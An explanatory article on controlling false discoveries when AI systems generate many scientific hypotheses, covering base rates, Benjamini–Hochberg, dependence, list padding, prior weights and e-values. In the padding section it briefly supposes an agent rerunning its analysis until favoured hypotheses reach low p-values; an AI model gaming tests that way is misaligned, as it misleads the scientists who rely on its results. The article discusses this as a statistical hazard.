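# Controlling false discoveries among AI-generated scientific hypotheses

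## Why testing many AI-generated hypotheses yields many false findings

A false discovery is a reported effect that does not exist, such as a benefit from a drug that does nothing or a link between a disease and an unrelated gene. Any statistical test can produce one by chance, and a study that runs thousands of tests will produce many unless the researchers take precautions. Geneticists have dealt with this problem for decades, but it is now much more widespread because systems built on large language models can read the literature on a disease, propose hundreds of explanations or treatments, and check some of them against existing data within hours. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that conjectures have become cheap and plentiful while refuting them remains slow and expensive.

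### What a single test can tell

The null hypothesis is that there is no effect of the kind claimed. In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, for example, it is that the two groups of patients fare equally well on average. A test turns the data into a p-value, which, if the null is true, falls at or below any level *t* with probability at most *t*. So when the null is true, a researcher who rejects it whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will do so at most 5% of the time. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error. Any rejected null is called a discovery, whether or not the rejection was right. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect, and it grows with the size of the effect and of the sample.

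In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated 100,000 trials of a useless treatment and 100,000 of a useful one, with 16 observations in each group. The useless treatment's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fell below 0.05. The useful treatment shifted the average by one standard deviation, and 78% of its p-values fell below 0.05, giving a power of 0.78.

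A test at the 0.05 level rejects 5% of true null hypotheses. The share of discoveries (rejected nulls) that are false can differ from 5% because it depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

### The arithmetic of base rates

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and researchers test each one with power 0.8 at a threshold of 0.05. They detect 40 of the 50 real effects. About 48 of the 950 false hypotheses (5%) also pass, so 54% of the roughly 88 discoveries are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, tests with the same power and threshold yield 8 true discoveries and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the discoveries are false.

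| True hypotheses among 1,000 | True discoveries (power 0.8) | False discoveries | Share false (power 0.8) | Share false (power 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 60% |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% | 76% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 98% | 99% |

The last column matters because small experiments often have low power. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* puts the power of many published neuroscience papers at about 30%.

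In general, with base rate π and threshold α,

share false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π].

Testing more hypotheses with the same base rate produces more false discoveries but does not change their share of all discoveries, because the formula does not include the number of hypotheses. Ten thousand hypotheses would give 400 true discoveries and 475 false ones, so 54% of the discoveries would still be false. That share rises when hypotheses are selected less carefully in order to test more of them. A laboratory that can run only twenty tests chooses its twenty best ideas, but there is little reason to be selective with a system that can run twenty thousand.

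*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) drew this conclusion for science at large. Ioannidis expressed the base rate as the odds *R*, the number of true hypotheses per false one, and showed that a discovery is more likely true than false only if power times *R* exceeds the significance threshold α. With power 0.8 and α = 0.05, there must be more than one true hypothesis for every 16 false ones. His example was a search through 100,000 genetic variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the search finds six of the ten along with some 5,000 false associations, so a variant that passes the test has roughly a 0.1% chance of affecting risk.

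Repeating the tests increases the share of discoveries that are false if people report only the successes. Suppose ten teams, or ten runs of an automated pipeline with fresh data each time, test all 1,000 hypotheses from the first example, and a hypothesis counts as a discovery if it passes any of the ten tests. Nearly all 50 real effects pass, but so do about 381 of the 950 false hypotheses, and the false share rises from 54% to 88%. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, meaning any fault of design, analysis or reporting that turns a negative result into a positive one. If that happens to a tenth of the negative results in the first example, 77% of the discoveries are false.

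Critics accepted the arithmetic but disputed its assumptions. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis's essay of the same title, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect. They objected that his model allows even a large body of studies to provide only modest evidence against a null hypothesis, which makes his conclusion partly circular. The simple calculation above has a related weakness, because it treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.00001 alike, though the second is much stronger evidence. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, challenged Colquhoun's illustrative base rate of 10%. They pointed out that if about 55% of the hypotheses scientists test are true, only 5% of their discoveries at the usual threshold are false. A rate of 55% may not be absurd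 for an experienced researcher testing a favourite idea, but nobody can assume it for the unfiltered output of a program that lists every explanation it can construct.

### Error rates for a whole list

In the example with 50 true hypotheses, 54% is a long-run figure. The false discovery proportion is the share of the reported discoveries in one run that are false, and it varies by luck: if the tests are independent, it will lie between roughly 46% and 62% in most runs. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the whole procedure. A method that holds the FDR at 10% can therefore still produce a particular list with 20% false entries. (Colquhoun used the same term for the error rate of isolated single tests, and in his *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) he conceded that "false-positive rate" might have caused less confusion.)

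The family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery, is a stricter measure. It exceeds one half with 14 independent tests of true nulls at the 0.05 level, and with 950 a false discovery is almost certain. The simplest way to hold the rate at 5% across 1,000 tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.00005. A test with power 0.8 at the usual threshold has power of about 0.1 at this one, so researchers would find about five of the 50 real effects. The correction may suit a short list of claims that will go straight into medical practice, but it misses too many real effects for a search meant to supply leads.

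Colquhoun advised a threshold of 0.001. Applied to the same example, it leaves one false discovery and about 16 true ones, and misses the other 34. A better option is to retest all 88 original discoveries on fresh data at the 0.05 level, which leaves about 32 true discoveries and two or three false ones, a false share of 7%. But this requires 88 more experiments, and in most sciences experiments are the scarce resource.

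### Where the hypotheses come from

Current systems produce hypotheses in a few ways, often combined. One is to start from the literature. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Agents (language models that plan steps, run code or tools, and act on the results) then search for relevant papers, summarise them and draft hypotheses. Other agents criticise the drafts, discard those with evident flaws and group near-duplicates.

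The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. A model compares two at a time, often by simulating a debate between experts, and each result adjusts their Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. The system then rewrites and combines the top-rated hypotheses and enters the results in the tournament. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the current version can explore thousands of research directions this way.

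Ranking hypotheses before testing them could help when few are true. Suppose the top 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses contain 25 of the 50 true ones. Testing only those 100 gives 20 true discoveries and about four false ones, so the share of discoveries that are false drops from 54% to 16%. But this works only to the extent that true hypotheses rank higher than false ones. An Elo rating is based on which hypotheses a model judged better in comparisons. If the model tends to prefer fluent or familiar ideas, the top 100 may contain no more than five true hypotheses, the number expected from a random draw.

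Other systems begin with data. An agent receives a dataset, writes and runs analysis code, reads the output and decides what to examine next. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines this kind of analysis with literature search. One of its agents interprets laboratory measurements and proposes follow-up experiments, as Clinical Laboratory International reported. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which agents investigate in rounds, and scientists select, refine or replace the hypotheses between rounds. People also use ordinary chatbots to look for hypotheses. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often asked the model what to investigate.

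### Three kinds of output

"Hypothesis" covers very different things in this literature, and a guarantee that suits one may be meaningless for another.

Statistical claims about a dataset are the easiest hypotheses to handle. For example, "Patients with this mutation survive for less time" has a definite null hypothesis, so an analyst can compute a p-value for it. For a list of many such claims, the natural guarantee is a limit on the list's false discovery rate (FDR). That limit depends on the p-values being valid, and they may not be if an agent tested a pattern on the same data in which it found the pattern.

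A ranked candidate is an object, such as a molecule or a material, that a model predicts will have some useful property. Gottweis and colleagues used their system to suggest existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and laboratories then measured whether those drugs inhibited tumour cells. Before that experiment, a drug has only a score, and an ordinary p-value can't be computed without a measurement of the drug's effect. The laboratory wants to know how many of the candidates it tests will fail, so a useful guarantee limits the expected share of failures among those selected. Providing that guarantee requires comparing the model's scores with the outcomes of candidates already tested.

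A free-form hypothesis is a claim in ordinary language, usually about a mechanism. The same system proposed that certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses. No single measurement can settle whether this is true, so a scientist must first translate it into measurable statements, such as that a particular viral tail allows the DNA to enter a particular species. Each translation can go wrong. A negative result may mean that the mechanism is false or that the scientist picked the wrong virus. A positive result can also mislead if the measured effect would have occurred under a rival mechanism. Statistical methods can limit the chance of wrongly rejecting the null in each experiment, or across a series of them, but they cannot show that the experiments tested the original claim.

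One project may test hypotheses at several stages. A proposed mechanism suggests a drug target, the target suggests a compound, and an analysis of patient records suggests who might benefit. Error control at one stage does not carry over to the next. For example, a compound can work in cells even if the proposed mechanism that led to it is wrong.

### Testing as the bottleneck

If experiments took no time or money, base rates would hardly matter, because researchers could retest every discovery until the false ones dropped out. So far, AI has made it easier to generate hypotheses than to test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical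 experiments and data collection, according to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

These are scientists' impressions, and Hall notes that recruiting respondents through online panels may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. The survey also doesn't measure how many of the hypotheses in the backlog are true, which matters most for the arithmetic above. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. The survey therefore can't show whether the backlog consists of good ideas that call for more laboratories or mostly false ones, for which better screening would help more.

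Laboratory capacity will grow slowly. Google DeepMind points out that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that automation does not make cells grow faster. In the meantime, much of the screening relies on cheap tests on existing data, and false positives from these tests use up scarce laboratory time. If a laboratory can follow up only 20 of the 88 discoveries in the first example and picks them at random, about 11 of its experiments will test effects that do not exist.

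Mathematics largely avoids this problem. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, with no 5% allowance for chance. A system can attempt a million false conjectures without adding one false theorem, so the base rate affects only how much computing it wastes. The formal statement may still not be the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, if a mistake in a definition means that no object has a certain property, a theorem about all objects with that property is trivially true, and Lean will accept its proof. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but that is far less work than repeating an experiment.

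## What the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure guarantees for a fixed list of hypotheses

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, takes a list of p-values and returns a set of discoveries whose false discovery rate (FDR) is at most a chosen level α. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction because it allows a few false discoveries in a long list. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still by far the most popular method of its kind. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, and it holds only if the researcher fixes the list and α before seeing any p-values.

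### The procedure

For a list of *m* hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest p-value with the threshold α*k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the null hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, reject none.

The table applies these steps to ten p-values.

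| Rank | p-value | Threshold at level 0.10 | Threshold at level 0.05 | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.51 |
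| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.85 |

At level 0.10 there are six discoveries, because 0.031 is below its threshold of 0.06 and none of the larger p-values meets its own threshold. At level 0.05 there are five, because 0.031 is just above its threshold of 0.030. The Bonferroni correction at level 0.10 requires a p-value of 0.01 or less and yields two discoveries.

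A result can count as a discovery even if its p-value is above its own threshold, as long as a larger p-value in the list is below its threshold. For example, if the fourth-smallest p-value were 0.022, it would be above its threshold of 0.020 at level 0.05, but the fifth would still be below 0.025, so all five results would count as discoveries.

The adjusted p-value is the lowest level at which a hypothesis becomes a discovery. Goeman (2026) stresses in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* that it depends on both the hypothesis and the rest of the list, so it can change when the rest of the list changes. This is easy to miss because software often prints the adjusted p-value next to each hypothesis, as if it were a property of that hypothesis alone.

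On longer lists the gain over Bonferroni can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, Bonferroni at the 5% level found about five real effects. If the tests are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg at level 0.10 finds about 20, along with two false ones. The cutoff adapts to the base rate, which doesn't have to be known in advance. If only ten of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, there are fewer small p-values, so the effective cutoff falls from about 0.002 to about 0.0002, and roughly two of the ten real effects pass. The teaching text *Multiple testing* (2026) has an example with 279 p-values from real data, where Benjamini–Hochberg yields 58 discoveries at level 0.05 and Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, yields 36.

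### Why it controls the FDR

If every null were true, about *mt* of the p-values would fall at or below a cutoff *t*. Dividing *mt* by the number of p-values that are actually at or below *t* gives a cautious estimate of the share of discoveries that are false. The procedure picks the largest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than α. In the table, *mt* is 0.6 at a cutoff of 0.06, and six p-values fall below that cutoff, so the estimate is 10%.

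The proof for independent p-values is short. Take a hypothesis *i* whose null is true, and let *R* be the number of discoveries. Hypothesis *i* adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion if it is among the discoveries, and 0 otherwise. Now let *R*′ be the number of discoveries if *i*'s p-value were replaced by zero. Lowering a p-value that already passes does not change the number of discoveries, so *R* = *R*′ whenever *i* passes, and *i* passes exactly when its p-value is at most α*R*′/*m*. Since *R*′ depends only on the other p-values, and *i*'s p-value is independent of them, the chance that *i* passes given those p-values is at most α*R*′/*m*. The expected contribution of *i* is therefore at most α*R*′/*m* × 1/*R*′ = α/*m*. There are at most *m* true nulls, so their expected contributions sum to at most α.

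If only *m*₀ of the nulls are true, the sum is α*m*₀/*m*, which is 9.5% in the example with 950 true nulls and a level of 10%. Because this is below α, some methods can use the difference to make more discoveries. One that Goeman describes first checks that the ordinary procedure rejects at least one hypothesis, then reruns it with *m* − 1 in place of *m*. In the table, this raises the sixth threshold at level 0.05 from 0.030 to 0.033, so the p-value of 0.031 passes. Goeman's own version, closed BH, gains more on long lists with many real effects. On one dataset of 4,919 hypotheses, it raised the number of discoveries at level 0.05 from 1,340 to 1,412.

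A run with no discoveries contributes zero to the FDR. If an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses and all are false, the procedure at level 0.10 makes no discoveries in at least 90% of runs, but every discovery in the remaining runs is false. A researcher holding a list of discoveries therefore cannot conclude that each has a 90% chance of being real.

The p-values must also be valid, and those that a program estimates by simulation may not be. Suppose the program generates 20 datasets without the effect and uses the share that look at least as extreme as the real data as the p-value. If the hypothesis is false, the real data will still be the most extreme of the 21 datasets about 5% of the time. The estimated p-value is then zero, which passes at any level, so about 45 of 950 false hypotheses would pass this way. Counting the real dataset among the simulated ones makes the p-value valid,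 but then it cannot fall below 1/21, which is too high to pass in most long lists. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) reports evaluations in which Benjamini–Hochberg, with p-values estimated from few null samples, substantially exceeded its target false discovery rate of 0.1.

The procedure needs the total number of hypotheses and all their p-values before it can decide on any of them, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out. An agent that keeps adding hypotheses as it works has no final *m*. A researcher also can't raise the level to 0.06 after seeing that the sixth hypothesis has an adjusted p-value of 0.052, just to count it as a discovery.

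### When the tests depend on one another

Tests of hypotheses that a model generates about one dataset are rarely independent, because they use the same patients, cells or measurements. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). Roughly, PRDS means that a low p-value for a true null can make other low p-values more likely, but not less likely. The formal definition uses "increasing" sets of p-value lists. A set *A* is increasing if raising any p-value in a list in *A* gives another list in *A*. PRDS requires that, for every increasing set *A* and every hypothesis *i* whose null is true, the probability that the full list of p-values falls in *A*, given that *i*'s p-value is at most *t*, does not decrease as *t* grows.

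Suppose researchers test whether each of ten drugs is better than placebo, using the same placebo group for every comparison. If that group happens to do badly, all ten drugs look good. One-sided tests like these satisfy PRDS if their test statistics are normally distributed and have no negative correlations. PRDS fails when a model proposes rival explanations, such as that a gene raises the risk of a disease and that it lowers it, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. It can also fail for two-sided tests, which can detect an effect in either direction, and for shares that add up to 100%, such as the proportions of cell types in a blood sample.

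PRDS is sufficient but not necessary for the procedure to control the false discovery rate. The two opposite claims about the gene have p-values *p* and 1 − *p*, which violate PRDS, but if the gene has no effect, the procedure at level 0.05 still makes a false discovery exactly 5% of the time.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, also from 2001, controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the p-values. It runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For ten hypotheses this sum is 2.93, so at level 0.10 the first three thresholds fall to 0.0034, 0.0068 and 0.0102, and only the two smallest p-values pass. For 1,000 hypotheses the sum is about 7.5, and the correction reduces the number of real effects found in the earlier example from about 20 to about 7.

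Whether researchers need that correction depends on how badly the uncorrected procedure can fail, and several results from 2026 address this for normally distributed test statistics. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed that the procedure can fail to control the FDR for two-sided tests under some patterns of correlation. Many statisticians had believed for some twenty years that it controlled the FDR under all of them. In the counterexample, which GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes, 96% of the nulls are true and a single random factor influences every test, pushing the real effects in the opposite direction from the others. Some values of the factor make the true nulls look more extreme and also increase the number of discoveries, which loosens the threshold when it should be tight. A batch of badly stored samples might have a similar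 effect in a real dataset.

In Dobriban's example, the FDR exceeds the level only slightly: it is a little above 0.0104 at level 0.01. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) shows that at level 0.05 the worst case is at least 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided ones. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves an upper bound that does not grow with the length of the list, provided that correlations fade with the distance between hypotheses, as they do along a genome. When all nulls are true, however, this bound at level 0.05 is about 15 times the level, which improves on the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor only for lists of more than a million tests. In less contrived settings, the procedure seems to control the FDR well. Goeman simulated 200 equally correlated tests,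 and the FDR stayed below 0.05 even where the conditions for the proof failed.

For most lists of ordinary tests, the uncorrected Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable choice. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction suits cases where a false discovery rate even modestly above the target would be harmful. The correction works under any dependence among the p-values, but only if they are valid, so it doesn't help an agent that tests a pattern on the data that suggested it.

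### Padding and near-duplicates

The thresholds loosen as the number of discoveries grows, so anyone who controls what goes on the list can influence the result. Suppose a model adds ten well-known facts to the ten hypotheses in the table, such as that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and all ten have tiny p-values. In the new list of 20, the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.031 moves from rank 6 to rank 16. Its threshold at level 0.05 is now 0.05 × 16/20 = 0.04, so it passes. Its adjusted p-value has fallen from 0.052 to 0.039, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. Adding one such fact would have been enough, since the threshold for rank 7 of 11 is 0.0318.

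The FDR of the longer list is still at most 5%, because the ten facts are correct discoveries and leave room for more errors. But readers care only about the new claims. Suppose a list consists of 100 known facts and 100 new hypotheses, and all the new hypotheses are false. At level 0.05, the procedure reports the 100 facts and on average between two and three of the new hypotheses. About 2.5% of the reported list is false, which is within the 5% limit, but every new claim on it is false. Without the facts, the procedure would have reported a new claim in at most 5% of runs; with them it does so in more than 90%. Adding more facts can't raise the threshold above α, but once the threshold reaches α, the procedure no longer corrects for multiple testing.

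A language model may pad a list without anyone intending it. Its proposals come from the literature it was trained on, so some will restate established results in new words. Near-duplicate hypotheses about a real effect also pad the list. For example, "carriers of the mutation die sooner" and "the mutation predicts poor survival" count as two discoveries, though one test supports both.

Near-duplicates of a false claim cause a different problem, because they pass or fail together. Suppose a list has 20 real effects with tiny p-values and 20 rewordings of one false claim. At level 0.05, the procedure selects only the 20 real effects in 19 runs out of 20, and selects all 40 hypotheses in the remaining run. The FDR is only 2.5% because it averages over runs, but the share of false discoveries in any one run is either 0 or 50%.

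The remedy is to remove known facts and merge duplicates before testing, looking only at what each hypothesis claims. The AI co-scientist groups similar drafts, and this step could be used to find duplicates. Merging after testing and keeping the smallest p-value in each group would not work, because the smallest of several p-values for one claim is no longer a valid p-value.

Altering a few p-values does more harm than padding, which leaves the p-values valid. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) showed this with data on credit card fraud. At level 0.10, the procedure flagged about 58 transactions on average, of which 9% were false alarms. After an attacker tampered with 20 scores, the procedure flagged 89, of which 31% were false alarms. The number of flagged transactions rose by more than 20 because each extra discovery loosened the threshold for the rest. An agent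 that reruns its analysis until a few favoured hypotheses reach low p-values could have the same effect.

### Picking from the list afterwards

Researchers seldom follow up every discovery on a list. Choosing some at random leaves the expected share of false discoveries unchanged, but choosing the most surprising ones may raise it, because surprising claims are more often false. In the list of 100 facts and 100 false hypotheses, a scientist who crosses out everything already known is left with only the false hypotheses.

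Xu and colleagues give an example from biology, where many researchers use a "volcano plot" to discard discoveries with small estimated effects. This can push the FDR of the remaining set above the target level. It can happen when small, noisy samples produce large estimates by chance, because the filter then removes well-measured small effects and keeps some false discoveries. Even keeping only the smallest p-values breaks the guarantee if the researcher decides how many to keep after seeing them.

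If a list contains even one false discovery, someone could select just that one and have a set that is 100% false. Keeping the FDR below α for every possible subset therefore means meeting a stricter requirement, which is to keep the family-wise error rate below α.

To get around this, *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2012) proposes a method that gives an upper limit on the number of false discoveries in any set of hypotheses the researcher picks. It uses closed testing, which tests every subset *S* of the hypotheses for the joint null that none of the effects in *S* exists. For a chosen set, the limit is the largest number of its members that belong to any one subset whose joint null is not rejected. One subset consists of exactly the true nulls, and its test rejects with probability at most α. Whenever it doesn't reject, the limit is correct for every set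 the researcher might choose, so they can change their choice any number of times.

For the ten p-values in the table, a common choice is the Simes test, which rejects the joint null for a subset if the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would make any discoveries when applied to it. At level 0.10, it gives 90% confidence that at most one of the six discoveries is false. The same confidence statement includes the claims that the four smallest p-values all belong to real effects and that at least one of 0.024 and 0.031 does. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that at least two of the six discoveries are real. The Simes test also needs assumptions about dependence, though only among the true nulls.

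Xu and colleagues extended closed testing to the FDR. They give each subset *S* of the hypotheses an e-value *e*(*S*) instead of a yes-or-no test. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if every null hypothesis in *S* is true. A researcher may report a set *R* if, for every *S*, the share of *R* that lies in *S* is at most α × *e*(*S*). When *S* is the set of true nulls, that share is the false discovery proportion, so its expected value is at most α. The researcher can look at the data before choosing among the sets that meet this condition, and there may be many.

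How much freedom this gives depends on the method, and Benjamini–Hochberg gives almost none. Goeman found that its closed form allows only swaps between hypotheses with similar p-values, in sets of the same size. The closed form of Benjamini–Yekutieli allows more choice and works under any dependence between p-values, but it finds fewer effects. In the dataset of 4,919 hypotheses, it found 677 at level 0.05, compared with 1,340 for Benjamini–Hochberg. If researchers know in advance that they care only about new claims, it is simpler to list only those.

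### Weights from a prior score

The ordinary procedure treats all hypotheses alike, although some are more plausible than others before any test. Weighted versions can favor the more plausible ones. The researcher gives each hypothesis a weight, with the weights averaging 1 over the list, then divides each p-value by its weight and runs the procedure on the results. A weight of 2 doubles the largest p-value with which a hypothesis can pass. *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016) lists several successful uses of weighted tests in genetics.

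A language model could supply the weights by scoring each hypothesis for plausibility. Suppose it gives a weight of 1.5 to the hypotheses in the table with p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.024, 0.031 and 0.20, and a weight of 0.5 to the other five. At level 0.05 there are still five discoveries, but the hypothesis with p-value 0.031 replaces the one with p-value 0.019.

Bad weights reduce power but do not raise the FDR. In the proof for independent tests, a true null with weight *w* contributes at most α*w*/*m* instead of α/*m*, and since the weights add up to *m*, the total is still at most α. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, suppose a model ranks 25 of the true ones in its top 100. If those 100 get a weight of 5 and the rest about 0.56, the procedure at level 0.10 finds about 25 real effects, compared with 20 without weights. If the ranking is no better than random,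 the weighted procedure finds about 17. Weighting is safer than testing only the model's top-ranked hypotheses, because a real effect that the model ranks too low can still pass with a low enough p-value.

These guarantees require that the weight of a true null carry no information about its p-value. Weights are legitimate if the researcher fixes them before the test data exist, or if the model computes them only from the wording of the hypotheses and from other data. *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm* (2016) learns weights from the p-values under test, but it uses a specified procedure with its own error analysis. No such analysis exists for plausibility judgments that a language model produces after receiving the results.

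Data-dependent weights can greatly increase the false discovery rate. Suppose all 1,000 hypotheses are false, and the model, after seeing the data, gives a weight of 10 to the 100 hypotheses with the smallest p-values and 0 to the rest. At level 0.10, the weighted procedure should report discoveries in at most 10% of runs, but it will do so in more than 90%.

A model's scores can also depend on the test data even if nobody includes the data in the prompt. Many public datasets in medicine and genetics are years old, and papers describing their results may be in the model's training data. If the model rates a link between a gene and a disease as plausible because it was trained on a paper that found the link in the same dataset, its score partly repeats the information in the p-value. Asking the model whether it was trained on the paper is not a reliable check. It is safer to test the hypotheses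 on data collected after the model's training ended, or on data that nobody has published or described.

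## E-values and error budgets for hypotheses tested one after another

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a complete list of p-values, but an agent proposes new hypotheses after reading the results of earlier ones. Rerunning the procedure each time a hypothesis arrives can reverse earlier decisions. Suppose the agent has tested only the six hypotheses with the smallest p-values in the table of the previous section. At level 0.05, all six count as discoveries because the largest p-value, 0.031, is below its threshold of 0.05. When the agent tests the other four, that threshold falls to 0.030 and the sixth hypothesis no longer counts as a discovery, perhaps after a laboratory has begun to follow it up. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes the same problem in clinical trials that add new drugs while others are still being tested, and in public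 databases that many research groups use at different times.

The agent may also keep adding data and retesting a single hypothesis, which makes ordinary p-values invalid. A researcher who applies a standard test at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches of data, stopping at the first significant result, will reject a true null about 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of batches, the researcher is certain to reject it eventually. E-values solve this problem because they can be anytime-valid, meaning their error guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops. To control errors across the growing list of hypotheses, statisticians use an error budget that each new test draws on.

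### Evidence as a bet

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Suppose researchers test a drug on pairs of similar patients, tossing a coin to decide which patient in each pair gets the drug and which gets a placebo. The null hypothesis is that either patient is equally likely to do better. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each pair in turn. The money is multiplied by 1.6 if the patient on the drug does better and by 0.4 if not. Under the null these multipliers average 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. If the drug wins in 16 of 20 pairs, the gambler ends with 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 dollars, so the e-value is about 47.

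A large e-value is unlikely under the null. When an e-value *E* is at least 1/α, α*E* is at least 1. Since α*E* is never negative, the probability that it is at least 1 is no more than its expected value, which is at most α under the null. Rejecting the null when the e-value reaches 20 therefore gives a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

The gambler's winnings multiply from pair to pair, and the product remains an e-value as long as each bet is fair given the earlier results. If the second multiplier *E*₂ has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first one was, then the expected value of *E*₁ × *E*₂ is at most that of *E*₁, and so at most 1. This running product is an e-process, meaning that it is an e-value whenever the researcher stops. The researcher can check it after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 20, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 under the null is still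 at most 5%.

Experiments can be combined in the same way. Suppose one laboratory obtains an e-value of 3, which is too weak to reject the null. A second laboratory reads the result, designs a new experiment and obtains an e-value of 8 from fresh data. The product is 24, which is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. POPPER, an agent system that tests free-form hypotheses through a series of experiments, combines its results this way.

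E-values from two analyses of the same data can be averaged but not multiplied. If each analysis gives an e-value of 5, the combined e-value is 5, not 25. The average is valid however the analyses depend on each other, and Vovk and Wang proved that no other rule treating the inputs alike does better when the dependence is unknown. Keeping only the largest e-value breaks the guarantee, just as keeping the smallest p-value does.

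This flexibility reduces power. For 16 wins in 20 pairs, a standard one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.006, whereas the e-value of 47 corresponds to a p-value of 1/47, or 0.021. Power also depends on the choice of bet. If the drug wins 60% of pairs, a gambler with multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4 will typically lose about 8% per pair, even though the drug works. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would typically gain about 2% per pair. The gambler can adjust the multipliers based on earlier pairs, but must set them before seeing the next result.

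### The e-BH rule

In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their rule, e-BH, sorts the *K* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *K*/(α*k*). The *k* hypotheses with the largest e-values are the discoveries.

This controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values, without a correction like Benjamini and Yekutieli's. Let *R* be the number of discoveries. Each false discovery adds 1/*R* to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value *e* is at least *K*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*K*. The false discovery proportion is therefore at most α/*K* times the sum of the e-values of all true nulls. There are at most *K* such e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. The expected value of a sum equals the sum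 of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so the proof needs no assumption about how the tests are related.

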